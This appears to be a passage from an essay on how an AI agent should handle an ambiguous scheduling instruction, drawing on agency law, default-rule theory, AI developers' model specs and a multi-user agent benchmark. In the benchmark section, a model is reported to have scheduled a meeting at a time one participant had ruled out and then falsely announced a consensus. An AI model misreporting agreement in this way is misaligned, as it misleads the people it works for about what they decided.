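Another objection is that the agent owes loyalty to the company, and if it gives the caterer's €1,800 the same weight as the company's own money, it is being generous at the company's expense.

The caterer's loss may become the company's. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, explains agency law by the idea that principals who choose to work through agents should bear the foreseeable consequences. Rasmusen points out that an agent's mistake may otherwise cost the principal nothing and fall entirely on an outsider. But the principal need not always pay. Rasmusen (2001), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, applies the principle that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most easily, which is sometimes the outsider. Dana could have avoided this loss by writing "12 June", and the caterer could have avoided it by asking a one-line question.

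A loyal agent can allow for this by estimating *r*, the probability that the company will have to pay the caterer's €1,800 if the dinner is on 5 June. As before, *p* is the probability that Dana meant 12 June. If the company also bears the cost of the flights, 12 June is the cheaper date for the company when:

*p* > (5,600 − 1,800*r*) / 6,000

| Probability that the company must pay the caterer | The agent should choose 12 June if *p* is above |
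|---|---|
| 0% | 93% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 100% | 63% |

The two probabilities are connected. If Dana meant 12 June, the caterer read the message correctly, and the company will struggle to avoid paying if it holds the dinner on 5 June. If the agent treats payment as certain in that case and as 30% likely if Dana meant 5 June, then with *p* at 70%, *r* is 79%. The expected cost to the company is then €3,522 for 5 June and €3,500 for 12 June, so even a strictly loyal agent should regard the dates as about equal.

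This reply fails when the company would not have to pay. The caterer may have noticed the ambiguity, may have signed terms that exclude such claims, or may decide that €1,800 is not worth a lawsuit. A guest who turned down another invitation for the 12th probably has no claim. The company can tell its agent in a standing instruction whether to count such losses anyway. If it hasn't, the agent should raise them with Dana.

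### What to do on discovering the conflict

If the agent stays silent after it sees both payments on Tuesday morning, it can add to the company's liability. Under section 2.05, a company that knows people hold a mistaken belief and may act on it has to take reasonable steps to tell them the facts. The section is about people who wrongly think that a deal is on the company's account, so it applies only by analogy to people who misread a date. But the reason for it also applies here, since a short message can stop the caterer from spending more.

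It is unclear whether the company counts as knowing information that only its software has received. Kleinberger explains that the law sometimes treats a principal as having information that its agent has. But in a Singapore case that Gilbert + Tobin describe, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market rate, and the courts looked at what the programmer knew because the programs had no minds. An AI agent can remove the doubt by giving Dana the information at once.

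The agent should tell Dana about the two payments even if it is already sure of the date. Section 2020 of the California Civil Code requires agents to use ordinary diligence to keep their principals informed of what they have done. *Holmes v. Cathcart*, a 1903 Minnesota case about an exchange of property, sets a broader duty. The court held that carrying out specific instructions does not necessarily complete an agent's duty, because the agent must also keep the principal informed of facts that affect the principal's interests.

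Meanwhile, the agent should pause anything it cannot undo, such as invitations with a date on them or a final order for food. It should also write to the caterer and the sales lead:

> The date of the supplier dinner isn't settled. "Next Friday" in Monday's message could mean 5 June or 12 June, and I've asked Dana which. Please don't commit any more money to either date for now. I'll write again by 17:00. What have you paid so far, when did you pay it, and can you get any of it back?

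The message leaves out who has paid for which date, because the agent may not be free to share one person's information with another. Anyone who reads the message also has a weaker claim to be repaid for what they spend afterwards. If the caterer reads it and then pays another €400 for staff on the 12th at noon, they know the date is uncertain and have little claim to that €400.

The agent should record how much each person paid and when, which message they relied on, when they learned of the problem, and any refund deadline. Good records helped decide *Moffatt*. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, while Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced.

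The caterer will probably ask whether the company will pay. "I'm sure we'll cover it" is a dangerous answer from an agent without authority to offer compensation. If the company normally lets the agent settle suppliers' claims, the promise may still bind the company. If not, the caterer may hire a second team for 5 June because of a promise that turns out to be worthless. Past practice can give an agent the authority it needs. In another of Kleinberger's examples, mechanics may keep giving regular customers a 10% discount because the owner has known about it for years without objecting. An agent without such authority should say that it has recorded the €1,800 and sent the details to Dana, but cannot say whether the company will pay.

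Dana may reply, "Don't tell the caterer yet." An agent has to follow lawful instructions, and there may be a good reason for a short delay. The agent should warn Dana that the company may have to pay for whatever the caterer spends in the meantime, and ask when it can tell the caterer. If the caterer asks about the date before then, the agent can say that it has nothing to confirm yet, but it must not say that the 12th is safe.

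## What to do when no answer comes

An agent needs a default for when no answer comes. Suppose it wrote to Dana at 11:00 on Tuesday and has had no reply by 16:30. After searching the company's files, it thinks there is a 60% chance that Dana meant 12 June. Its hold on the venue lapses in half an hour. If it does nothing and the company can't find another room, the €4,400 for staff and flights is lost and there is no dinner.

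Judges need defaults too, because they have to decide questions that contracts leave open. In *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, Boardman (2013) defines a default rule as one that tells a court how to fill a gap in a contract, and that the parties can replace with their own term. Scholars justify such rules in several ways, some of which suit an AI agent much better than others.

### What most people would have wanted

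A majoritarian default is the term most parties would have chosen if they had thought about the question. In American sales law, for example, if a buyer and seller leave the price open, the buyer owes a reasonable price at the time of delivery. According to the encyclopedia entry *Contract Law*, lawmakers expect most people to leave such rules in place, so they choose ones that allocate rights and duties efficiently.

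An agent could apply this idea to the words by choosing the Friday that most people mean by "next Friday". It would then pick the wrong day for people who use the phrase unusually, just as the models in *Generative Gap Filling* did worst on unusual contract terms. The agent could instead apply the idea to the situation by doing what most principals would want once two people have paid and nobody can reach the author.

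It is better still to consider what this particular principal would want. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that when an operator (a business that deploys the model) gives ambiguous instructions, Claude should consider what the operator "would most plausibly want". An agent that knows little about Dana has to fall back on what principals in general want.

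Suppose the company, the caterer and the sales lead had met on Monday morning to agree on a rule for ambiguous messages. They would have had good reason to choose a rule that picks the date with the lower expected total loss, since they could have shared the savings. This supports counting the caterer's €1,800 along with the company's money.

Imagining the Monday meeting does not settle who should bear the loss. In *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, Ben-Shahar (2009) points out that some gaps in contracts, such as a missing price, are only about how to divide money, so no term is best for both sides. He explores filling these gaps with the term the parties would have reached given their bargaining power. Under that approach, a large company might have insisted that a small caterer carry its own costs. The agent can use the imagined meeting to choose a date, but it should not conclude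 that the caterer would have agreed to go unpaid.

### Making the better-informed person speak up

In 1989 the law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner proposed that courts should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term the parties would not have wanted. This "penalty default" disfavours the party who knows more, which gives that party a reason to speak up beforehand and agree on something else.

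The standard example is *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft and the mill stood idle. The carrier did not have to pay for the lost profits, because it had no reason to expect them. Under that rule, a miller who wants more protection has to tell the carrier what a delay would cost, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

Scholars disagree about whether courts use penalty defaults. The law professor Eric Posner (not the judge in *Colfax*) called the idea "a theoretical curiosity" in 2006. The economist Maskin, in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, asked whether there is any theoretical case for them, and Ayres replied to both critics. Boardman argues that at least one penalty default exists but works badly. Courts read unclear insurance policies against the insurer, partly to make insurers write more clearly.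 But policyholders are hard to inform, and insurers have little reason to redraft when their competitors face the same rule and customers pay for it in the end.

At 16:30, choosing the date that is worse for Dana would be a needlessly harmful way to teach Dana to write clearly. Dana can respond to a rule only if Dana knows it in advance, and probably did not realise on Monday that the message was unclear. On Wednesday the agent could ask Dana to write dates in figures from now on.

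A penalty does much less harm before anyone relies on the message. The company could announce that its agent will not change a booking based on "next Friday" until someone gives a date in figures. On Monday, this would have taken Dana, the only person who knew the answer, a few seconds.

By Tuesday the agent has seen both payments, so it knows more about the conflict than Dana does. Ayres and Gertner's reasoning then suggests a rule that disfavours the agent's side if the agent stays silent. The company could write this rule into its contract with the agent's supplier, who would pay when the agent noticed two readings and acted on one without telling anyone. Like an insurer, the supplier might just raise its prices, but a supplier whose agents report ambiguities could charge less than its competitors.

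### Reading the words against their author

Under section 206 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts, courts choosing between reasonable meanings generally prefer the one that works against whoever supplied the words, a rule known as *contra proferentem*. In *Tam Wing Chuen v Bank of Credit and Commerce Hong Kong Ltd* (1996), Lord Mustill explained that people who propose the wording of an agreement have presumably looked after their own interests, so if the words leave it doubtful whether they get some benefit, they probably don't.

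The U.S. Supreme Court examined the rule in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019). A hacker had tricked a Lamps Plus employee into disclosing tax information about some 1,300 colleagues. One of them, Frank Varela, sued on behalf of the group. His employment contract sent disputes to arbitration but left it unclear whether employees could arbitrate as a group. A lower court read the contract against Lamps Plus, which had written it, and allowed group arbitration.

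The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts use the rule only after they have failed to discover what the parties intended, and that it serves fairness and public policy instead of intent. The rule therefore could not show that Lamps Plus had agreed to group arbitration, and federal law requires that agreement. The Court left the rule in place for ordinary contracts.

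An agent at 16:30 has also run out of ordinary methods, but this last resort suits it poorly. The author of an instruction is usually the agent's principal, so the agent would be choosing a reading because it disadvantages the person it works for, which an agent with a duty of loyalty cannot do. Lord Mustill's reason doesn't apply either, because Dana was not using "next Friday" to gain an advantage over anyone.

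The rule may not produce an answer. According to *Construction Against The Draftsman*, part of a guide to New York contract law, courts read an ambiguous offer as the person who accepted it understood it. This points to 12 June when applied to the caterer, but to 5 June when applied to the sales lead.

The agent should still know the rule, because a court might apply it to the company later. If the caterer sues, the company is more likely to have to pay the €1,800 because Dana wrote the message, and a loyal agent should include that risk in its estimate. The rule is also useful when somebody else wrote the words. If the venue's cancellation terms are unclear, the agent can argue for the reading that favours the company, but it shouldn't count on winning when it chooses a date.

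### Keeping both dates open

Sometimes an agent can satisfy both readings. In one of Anthropic's examples, an operator tells Claude to respond only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The operator may have wanted English whatever the user's language, or may have cared only about formality. If the context doesn't help, Claude might reply formally in both languages. The company can't hold the dinner twice as easily, but the agent can put off the choice.

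The agent can ask the venue to extend the hold, or reserve both Fridays provisionally and cancel one later. It can also do only the work that both readings require, such as agreeing the menu and checking the guest list, and leave the date off everything it sends. This is consistent with the advice in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) that a model should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

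Delay is not always neutral, however. In the Privy Council case *National Commercial Bank Jamaica Ltd v. Olint Corp Ltd* (2009), a bank wanted to close a customer's accounts after press reports that the customer was running a Ponzi scheme. The customer asked for an order keeping the accounts open until trial. Lord Hoffmann said that people often describe such orders as preserving the status quo, but that it is "impossible to stop the world pending trial". Keeping the accounts open would have exposed the bank to legal claims and damage to its reputation.

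He advised courts to take the course likely to cause "the least irremediable prejudice". He also thought it pointless to argue about whether an order requires someone to act or to refrain, because its practical consequences are what matter. Developers could make the same mistake by treating inaction as an agent's safe option.

In Dana's case, waiting favours 12 June, because the 5th is only three days away. Suppose the venue will hold both Fridays free of charge until Wednesday morning, but ordering food that late adds €900 to the cost of a dinner on the 5th. At 60%, the figures are:

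| | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Confirm 5 June on Tuesday | €3,600 |
| Confirm 12 June on Tuesday | €3,800 |
| Wait, and Dana replies | €2,640 |
| Wait, get no reply, and confirm 5 June | €4,500 |
| Wait, get no reply, and confirm 12 June | €3,800 |

If the agent chooses on Tuesday, 5 June is the cheaper date. If it waits and hears nothing, 12 June is cheaper, even though the agent knows no more about what Dana meant. If there is a 50% chance of a reply overnight, waiting has an expected cost of €3,220 and is still worthwhile. Below about 17%, the agent should choose on Tuesday.

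A deadline that applies to only one date has a similar effect. If the airline stops giving refunds on Tuesday evening, extending the venue hold until Wednesday makes the 12th more expensive to choose. So before it waits, the agent should list what would be lost for each date in the meantime.

### Working out the better date

American judges do a similar calculation when they have to act before a trial. In the Seventh Circuit's *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), a maker of surgical staplers had ended its contract with a distributor, leaving the distributor with unsold stock valued at between $10 million and almost $30 million. Because the maker was insolvent, the distributor might never collect damages even if it won at trial. A trial judge ordered the maker to honor the contract until then.

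Richard Posner, the judge who also wrote the *Colfax* opinion, reduced the decision to a formula. The judge should grant the order if:

*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*_d

*P* is the probability that the plaintiff, here the distributor, will win at trial. *H*ₚ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and *H*_d is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Harm to third parties counts toward the error that would cause it. A plaintiff with only a 40% chance of winning can get the order if a wrong refusal would do more than one and a half times as much harm as a wrong grant. Posner offered the formula as an aid to thought and not as a new legal standard, since judges can rarely put numbers on the probability or the harms.

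The agent can put numbers on most of them. If it confirms 5 June and Dana meant the 12th, the loss is €4,800, when the right choice would have lost €2,600, so the mistake costs €2,200. If it confirms 12 June and Dana meant the 5th, the loss is €5,600 instead of €1,800, so that mistake costs €3,800. With *p* as the probability that Dana meant 12 June, the agent should confirm the 12th if:

2,200*p* > 3,800(1 − *p*)

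This is true when *p* is above 3,800/6,000, or about 63%. The same threshold follows from a more general formula. Let *F* be the part of the flight money nobody can recover, *C* the part of the catering money nobody can recover, and *M* the cost of missing the date Dana meant:

Threshold = ½ + (*F* − *C*) / 2*M*

If nobody has paid, or if both have lost the same amount, the threshold is 50% and the agent should follow the likelier reading. The agent needs more evidence for the 12th with each extra euro at risk on the flights. If the two payments differ by more than *M*, one date is cheaper whatever Dana meant.

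The table applies the formula at a probability of 60%.

| Situation | Threshold for 12 June | Expected cost of 5 June | Expected cost of 12 June | Cheaper date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has paid | 50% | €1,800 | €1,200 | 12 June |
| Both have paid and can recover nothing | 63% | €3,600 | €3,800 | 5 June |
| The airline will refund €1,000 | 47% | €3,600 | €2,800 | 12 June |

The payments change the choice from the 12th to the 5th, and the refund changes it back to the 12th. Posner's formula also leaves out harm that someone can repair later.

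These figures count everyone's losses. An agent that counts only the company's money and expects no claim from the caterer would choose 5 June at 60% with or without the refund, because its threshold falls only from 93% to 77%, still above 60%. The company should decide in advance which losses its agent should count.

### Whether the payments should outweigh the likelier meaning

By this calculation, at 60% the agent should confirm a date that Dana probably did not mean. The best argument for doing so is that Dana cares about what happens to the dinner and the company's money, not about whether the agent guessed a word correctly. If Dana could see both payments but couldn't remember which Friday the message meant, Dana would presumably want to know which date was cheaper. An agent that always follows the likelier reading would lose €200 more on average each time this situation arose.

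However, the agent would be acting on a reading it thinks is probably wrong, which may exceed its actual authority. It also knows some costs better than others. The flights and the staff have invoices, but the files may not show why Dana wants a particular Friday. A chief executive may be free only on the 12th, for instance. The €3,000 for missing Dana's date is meant to cover such reasons, and is the least certain number in the calculation. If the true figure were €5,000, the threshold would fall to 58% and 12 June would be cheaper, at €4,600 against €4,800.

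The objection about authority is weaker than it looks, because authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes Dana wants done now, and most principals who could not be reached would want the agent to avoid the larger expected loss. The objection about hidden costs is stronger. If the likelier meaning has a 60% probability, the payments outweigh it only if missing Dana's date costs less than €4,000. The agent should look for any sign that it costs more, and consider how far it trusts its 60% estimate, since 64% would reverse the choice.

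If the agent finds nothing, 5 June remains the better default, but only narrowly, so it matters which choice Dana can more easily undo. The company can postpone the dinner from the 5th to the 12th but can't move it back once the 5th has passed. That also favours 5 June, provided the venue keeps the 12th free and the caterer doesn't cancel the staff yet.

None of this applies when the agent knows which date Dana meant. If Dana wrote "12 June" and the 5th would save €200, the agent should confirm the 12th and mention the saving, because choosing the 5th would overrule Dana's instruction rather than interpret it.

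### Telling Dana what the agent assumed

The United Nations convention on contracts for the international sale of goods gives sellers a procedure for acting when a buyer stays silent, reproduced in CISG-online's *Art. 65 CISG*. Suppose a buyer orders 200 chairs and agrees to choose the colour later, but never does. The seller can ask, wait a reasonable time, and then choose a colour that meets any buyer requirements it knows of. It must tell the buyer which colour it chose and allow a reasonable time for the buyer to choose a different one. If the buyer doesn't, the seller's choice is binding.

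An agent can follow the same steps. After confirming the venue on Tuesday, it might write to Dana:

> I didn't hear from you, so I've confirmed the supplier dinner for Friday 5 June. I think you more likely meant 12 June, but the 5th had the lower expected cost because the flights cost more than the catering staff. The venue can switch us to the 12th for €150 if you reply "12 June" by 10:00 tomorrow. If I don't hear from you by then, I'll treat the 5th as final and send the invitations.

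The agent states the assumption because Dana may otherwise think the confirmed booking means the message was clear. It gives its reason so that Dana can correct a wrong figure as well as a wrong date. It also explains how to undo the choice, so Dana doesn't have to work out whether a change is still possible and what it would cost.

The deadline matters most to other people, so the agent should tell them about it too. Until it passes, the caterer has to keep staff for the 12th without knowing whether anyone will need them, and the guests cannot safely plan their week. Afterwards, they can spend money on the 5th without risking that it's the wrong date.

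Even if Dana can meet the deadline, Dana's silence is weaker evidence of agreement than the buyer's silence in the sale of chairs, because the buyer had agreed to make the choice and Dana may not know there is one to make. The agent should therefore record 5 June as its own assumption, not as Dana's decision.

Announcing a default beforehand can make silence more informative. Suppose the agent wrote at 11:00 that it would confirm 5 June, and there is a 50% chance that Dana read the message. If Dana read it, Dana would certainly have objected to the wrong date. The chance of silence is then 50% if Dana meant the 12th and 100% if Dana meant the 5th. If no reply comes, the probability that Dana meant 12 June falls from 60% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 43%. If Dana has been on a plane all day, silence is not evidence for either date, and the probability stays at 60%.

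For the same reason, the agent should not change an announced default without telling Dana. If the airline offers the €1,000 refund at 15:00, the 12th becomes cheaper, but Dana may have read the earlier message and stayed silent because the 5th was right. The agent should send the new figures and the new default at once, and ask the venue for more time if Dana needs longer to reply.

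## Who may settle the meaning

If an agent cannot tell what Dana meant, it can defer to someone entitled to choose the date. That person is not always the person who can explain the message.

### Four positions

The author of an instruction knows best what it meant and can usually replace it. A superior can also replace it, even without knowing what the author meant. A peer may control part of the same task. An outsider may have spent money relying on an instruction but have no power to give instructions.

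| Position | In the dinner case | Can explain what Dana meant | Can choose the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Dana | Yes | Yes, while in charge of the dinner |
| Superior | The chief operating officer | Only by passing on evidence | Yes |
| Equal with authority over part of the task | The sales lead, who arranges guests' travel | Only by passing on evidence | No |
| Outsider who relied | The caterer | Only by passing on evidence | No |

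Even Dana may have only one of these powers. If the company moved Dana to a different job on Tuesday morning, Dana could still explain Monday's message, but the new head of events would choose the date. The agent would need to ask Dana what the message meant and the new head what to do.

The sales lead has no authority over the date but could still influence it by spending more on plans that assume the 5th. If anyone makes a payment after learning of the dispute, the agent should therefore tell whoever decides the date.

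The caterer cannot instruct the agent, but may refuse to work on 5 June or hold the company to a date it has already agreed to. If the caterer writes "Please confirm the 12th", the agent should treat this as a request from someone who may have rights against the company.

### A superior is not the principal

DeMott, who connects interpreting instructions with loyalty, uses the example of a company called Zoo, Inc. The chief executive is the agent's superior, but the agent's principal is Zoo, Inc. itself. The chief executive is also an agent of the company, and the right to direct others comes from the company.

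Usually this makes no difference, because a chief executive's instruction is the company's instruction. But suppose the chief executive of Dana's company tells the AI agent to choose 12 June so that the company can pay the chief executive's brother to play the piano. The chief executive outranks Dana, but the agent owes its loyalty to the company. It should check whether someone without a personal interest, such as the finance director, has approved the arrangement, because the instruction itself shows a conflict of interest. It should not question every senior person's motives, since it would then be little use to anyone.

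Seniority can also mislead an agent when nobody is acting selfishly. The finance director may outrank Dana but have no say over event dates. The agent should therefore look for the person the company has put in charge of this decision, who may be quite junior.

### Explaining an old instruction and giving a new one

Suppose Dana sees the two payments and replies at 14:00, "I meant the 5th." That may be true, but Dana may also have noticed that wasted flights would come out of the events budget, while wasted staff would cost the caterer. Or Dana may have had no date in mind on Monday, which would make the reply a new decision.

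The agent should confirm 5 June either way, because Dana is in charge of the dinner and wants it on that date. The difference between an explanation and a new instruction matters for the money people have already spent. An explanation is a claim about what Monday's message meant when they relied on it, while a new instruction changes what the agent does from Tuesday onwards and cannot make anyone's earlier reading unreasonable.

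Under the objective approach and the rule in *Ireland v. Livingston*, someone who writes an ambiguous instruction has little freedom to choose a convenient meaning afterwards. The sales lead should not lose reimbursement for the flights just because Dana later prefers the other date.

Dana's explanation is still evidence, but Dana's interest in the answer weakens it. Suppose the agent thought there was a 70% chance that Dana meant 12 June. If Dana meant the 5th, Dana would certainly say so now. If Dana meant the 12th, suppose there is a 40% chance that Dana would still name the 5th, perhaps sincerely, because that date now looks like the obvious choice. After the reply, the probability that Dana meant 12 June is:

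(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 48%

The agent should therefore treat the two readings of the original instruction as almost equally likely, even though it now knows which date to book. The same answer on Monday, before anyone had paid, would have been much stronger evidence. So would an answer against Dana's interest.

The agent should record the decision and the explanation separately: "At 14:00 on Tuesday, Dana chose 5 June. Dana also said that Monday's message had meant 5 June." It should tell the caterer that the dinner will be on 5 June, but not that it was always going to be on 5 June, because the agent would then be taking the company's side on a question it cannot answer.

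The same applies when a superior explains what someone else meant. If the chief operating officer writes, "Dana obviously meant the 5th, so book that," the agent should book the 5th because the chief operating officer has the authority to choose the date. The word "obviously" isn't evidence of what Dana meant unless Dana told the chief operating officer the date.

### How a neutral holder deals with rival claims

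Interpleader is a court procedure for someone who holds property that two other people claim. Suppose a life insurer owes $100,000 and both a widow and a former wife say the policy names them. If the insurer pays the widow and a court later finds for the former wife, the insurer may have to pay twice. Instead, it can hand the $100,000 to a court and let the two women argue over it there. American federal law allows this for sums of $500 or more if the claimants come from different states.

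Interpleader settles who gets the property, but not every dispute connected with it. In *State Farm v. Tashire* (1967), a bus and a pickup truck had collided in California, killing two people and injuring dozens. The truck driver's insurer owed at most $20,000, so it paid that sum into court and asked the court to make everyone bring all their claims there. The US Supreme Court let the insurer hand over the $20,000, but did not let it force the passengers to bring their claims against the bus company in the same case.

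Escrow holders face rival claims more often. An escrow holder keeps money or documents for two parties and releases them when the conditions in their joint instructions are met. If a house sale collapses, for example, the buyer may demand back the deposit held in escrow while the seller demands it as compensation. The holder normally keeps the money until both sign the same instruction or a court orders it to pay one of them. If the parties stay deadlocked, it can use interpleader.

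A neutral holder does not decide between the buyer's claim and the seller's. Neither gave it the power to defeat the other's claim, and it would have to answer to the loser if it guessed wrong. It must keep the property safe, tell both sides about the conflict and pass the question to someone who can decide it.

### How far the agent is neutral

An AI agent is in a similar position when two employees of equal standing give it opposite instructions. Both speak for the company, so the agent's loyalty to the company gives it no reason to prefer either of them. Within a company, someone both employees answer to fills the role of the court. As in *Tashire*, the agent can ask that person to choose the date without also asking them to decide who should pay for the flights and the staff.

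The agent works for the company, so it is not neutral. If the agent told the caterer that it was "only holding the booking until you and Dana agree", the caterer might trust it with information that the company should not have.

An agent can also lose its neutrality through its own mistakes. Traditionally, a holder could not use interpleader if it had an interest in the property or had made a separate commitment to one of the claimants. If the agent told the sales lead on Monday that flights for the 5th "should be fine", a decision for the 5th would hide that mistake, so the agent should include the message when it describes the dispute.

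The biggest difference is that the agent has a deadline. Money in a court's account will still be there after a year of argument, but the venue's hold lapses at 17:00. Courts face the same problem with perishable goods, and can order someone to sell them and keep the proceeds until the dispute is over. The agent can do something similar by paying for a longer hold or reserving both Fridays. If it can do neither, refusing to choose will lose the venue, so the neutral holder's rule no longer protects anyone.

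### What developers' rules leave open

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both rank the people whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's term "developer" roughly corresponds to Anthropic's "operator".

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Give a robust answer or make a safe guess, and state any assumptions | Consider what the person most plausibly wanted |
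| When to ask | Before a potentially costly action, if the instruction may be a mistake or its source is unclear | Especially just before a potentially destructive action |
| Ranking | OpenAI, then developers, then users | Anthropic, then operators, then users, but not as a strict order |
| Third parties | Consider their likely preferences and disrupt them as little as possible | Treat their instructions as information, and still show them consideration |
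| Users who disagree | A later message at the same level replaces an earlier one | The operator can give users authority over different areas |

OpenAI's rule about later messages works well when one person has changed their mind, but between two people it lets whoever writes last decide. If Dana's deputy wrote "12 June" at 15:00 and the sales lead wrote "5 June" at 15:05, the agent would switch to the 5th, and the deputy could switch it back a minute later. OpenAI's chain of command puts all users on one level, so it does not rank these two.

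A company can fill this gap itself, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's. It could tell the agent, "The head of events decides event dates, and the deputy decides when the head of events is away." Neither the deputy nor the sales lead could then override that rule by sending another message. OpenAI also tells its models to resolve conflicts by considering what the higher authority and the overall purpose imply, which may help when the company's instructions don't mention dates.

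Anthropic's constitution comes closer to the dinner case. It gives the example of one user in charge of a project's design and another in charge of its resources, and compares the norms to those of complex human organisations. But it relies on the operator to explain who controls what. It also leaves open what Claude should do where the two areas overlap. They overlap here because moving the dinner changes both the event and the guests' travel.

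Under the constitution, if another AI agent relays an approval that it had no authority to give, Claude should treat this as a report that someone approved, and check it when the consequences are serious. For example, if the deputy's AI assistant wrote, "Dana has approved the 12th," Dana's agent should look for Dana's approval before confirming the venue.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its rules around five values, including care, faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as including attention to the circumstances of people affected. That gives a model more reason to consider the caterer, but no way to weigh the caterer's loss against the company's.

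The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, so the gap in the rules for users with equal authority probably remains. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. A case in which two colleagues with equal authority give opposite instructions would be a better test.

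OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level, which nobody can override, to the user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. This could matter when several people share an agent. Letting a user waive the rule is reasonable if that user alone bears the consequences, but the sales lead should not be able to waive it when the deputy would be harmed.

The new version also warns models not to treat a prediction about what a user might eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". An agent may predict that Dana would pick 5 June after seeing the figures, and may use that date as its default, but it cannot tell the deputy that Dana has decided.

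### Experiments with several users

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models in simulated workplaces where several people instruct the same assistant. They describe the assistant's task as choosing the action *a* that gives the largest value of:

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *U*ᵢ(*a*)

*U*ᵢ measures how well the action serves user *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that user's priority. The assistant must also obey any rules about authority and who may see which information.

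The formula leaves open who decides, because someone has to choose the weights. Suppose the deputy would score 12 June at 10 and 5 June at 4, while the sales lead would score them at 3 and 8. With equal weights, 12 June wins by 13 to 12. If the sales lead's scores count double, 5 June wins by 20 to 16.

Yang and colleagues ran three sets of tests on an AI assistant. In the first, people with different levels of authority gave instructions that sometimes conflicted. For example, a chief executive ordered a halt to the development of a new model, while an engineer asked to continue it and write about it on a personal blog. The assistant had to choose which instructions to accept, and in a separate test it had to carry them out. In the second set, it had to guard restricted information, such as salaries, from people without permission to see it. In the third, it had to schedule a meeting for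 people with different commitments, some of whom revealed them only when asked.

The table shows the scores of five models out of 100. The score for choosing instructions combines precision and recall, as Ask-F1 does.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Keeping information private | Serving authorised people | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
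| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |

The best models applied a ranking well once they had one, but they did worse when people disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy in carrying out instructions fell from 94.2% for compatible instructions to 86.8% for conflicting ones. GLM-5.3's fell less, from 94.2% to 91.2%. GPT-5.2 scored poorly at choosing which instructions to follow, partly because it accepted fewer than half of those it should have.

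Scheduling was the hardest task. Llama 3 70B, an older model, proposed Wednesday at 10:30 although one required participant had written that this time was impossible. It then announced a consensus and finalised the meeting. An agent that handled the dinner this way would tell the deputy and the sales lead that they had agreed on a date when they had not.

Yang and colleagues also reran the scheduling tests with one organiser who knew everyone's calendar and spoke for the whole group. The four models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, although the participants' constraints were the same. A company could therefore help its agent by naming one person to collect colleagues' views and give a single instruction, which would also settle whose instruction counts.

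The tests do not show which person a model sides with when two people of equal authority give conflicting instructions. In the test of carrying out instructions, the prompt required models to follow the person with higher authority whenever two instructions conflicted, but gave no rule for a tie. Yang and colleagues describe their work as a test of whether models comply with explicit policies.

### Forceful messages and senior titles

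It would be worrying if an agent chose the date that the more insistent colleague wanted. Yang and colleagues suggest, though they did not measure it, that models may favour assertive wording because their training usually rewards them for satisfying one user and gives them no way to resolve conflicts between several.

The closest evidence comes from the tests on restricted information, in which some people without permission used pressure or urgency to try to get it. Scores stayed fairly stable under these attacks. But refusing an urgent request for a secret is different from choosing between two legitimate colleagues, and a model could do the first reliably while still giving way to the more forceful colleague. A company could test this by giving its agent the same disagreement twice, with the deputy writing forcefully in one version and the sales lead in the other, and checking that the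 date stays the same.

Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title, and told the models that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, which suggests that it partly followed seniority instead of the stated ranking. An agent that does this might favour a deputy over a sales lead because of their titles, without checking what either person is allowed to decide.

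When Yang and colleagues added a register of each person's role and authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3 30B's accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 5.8. A company that writes down who decides event dates should therefore test whether its agent follows the rule.

### Keeping one user's information from another

To resolve a disagreement, an agent may have to use information it cannot share. Suppose Dana told it in confidence that the company will drop one of the suppliers on 9 June and wants to do so before the dinner. That strongly favours 12 June, but the deputy and the sales lead may not be allowed to know the reason.

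Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes a similar example from the October 2026 Model Spec. A user who mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant. The message must not reveal the pregnancy. In the dinner case, the agent can likewise use Dana's information to estimate what Dana meant, but it should leave the supplier out of its messages. If someone asks for its reasons, it can say that it is not free to share everything Dana has told it, but it should not invent another reason.

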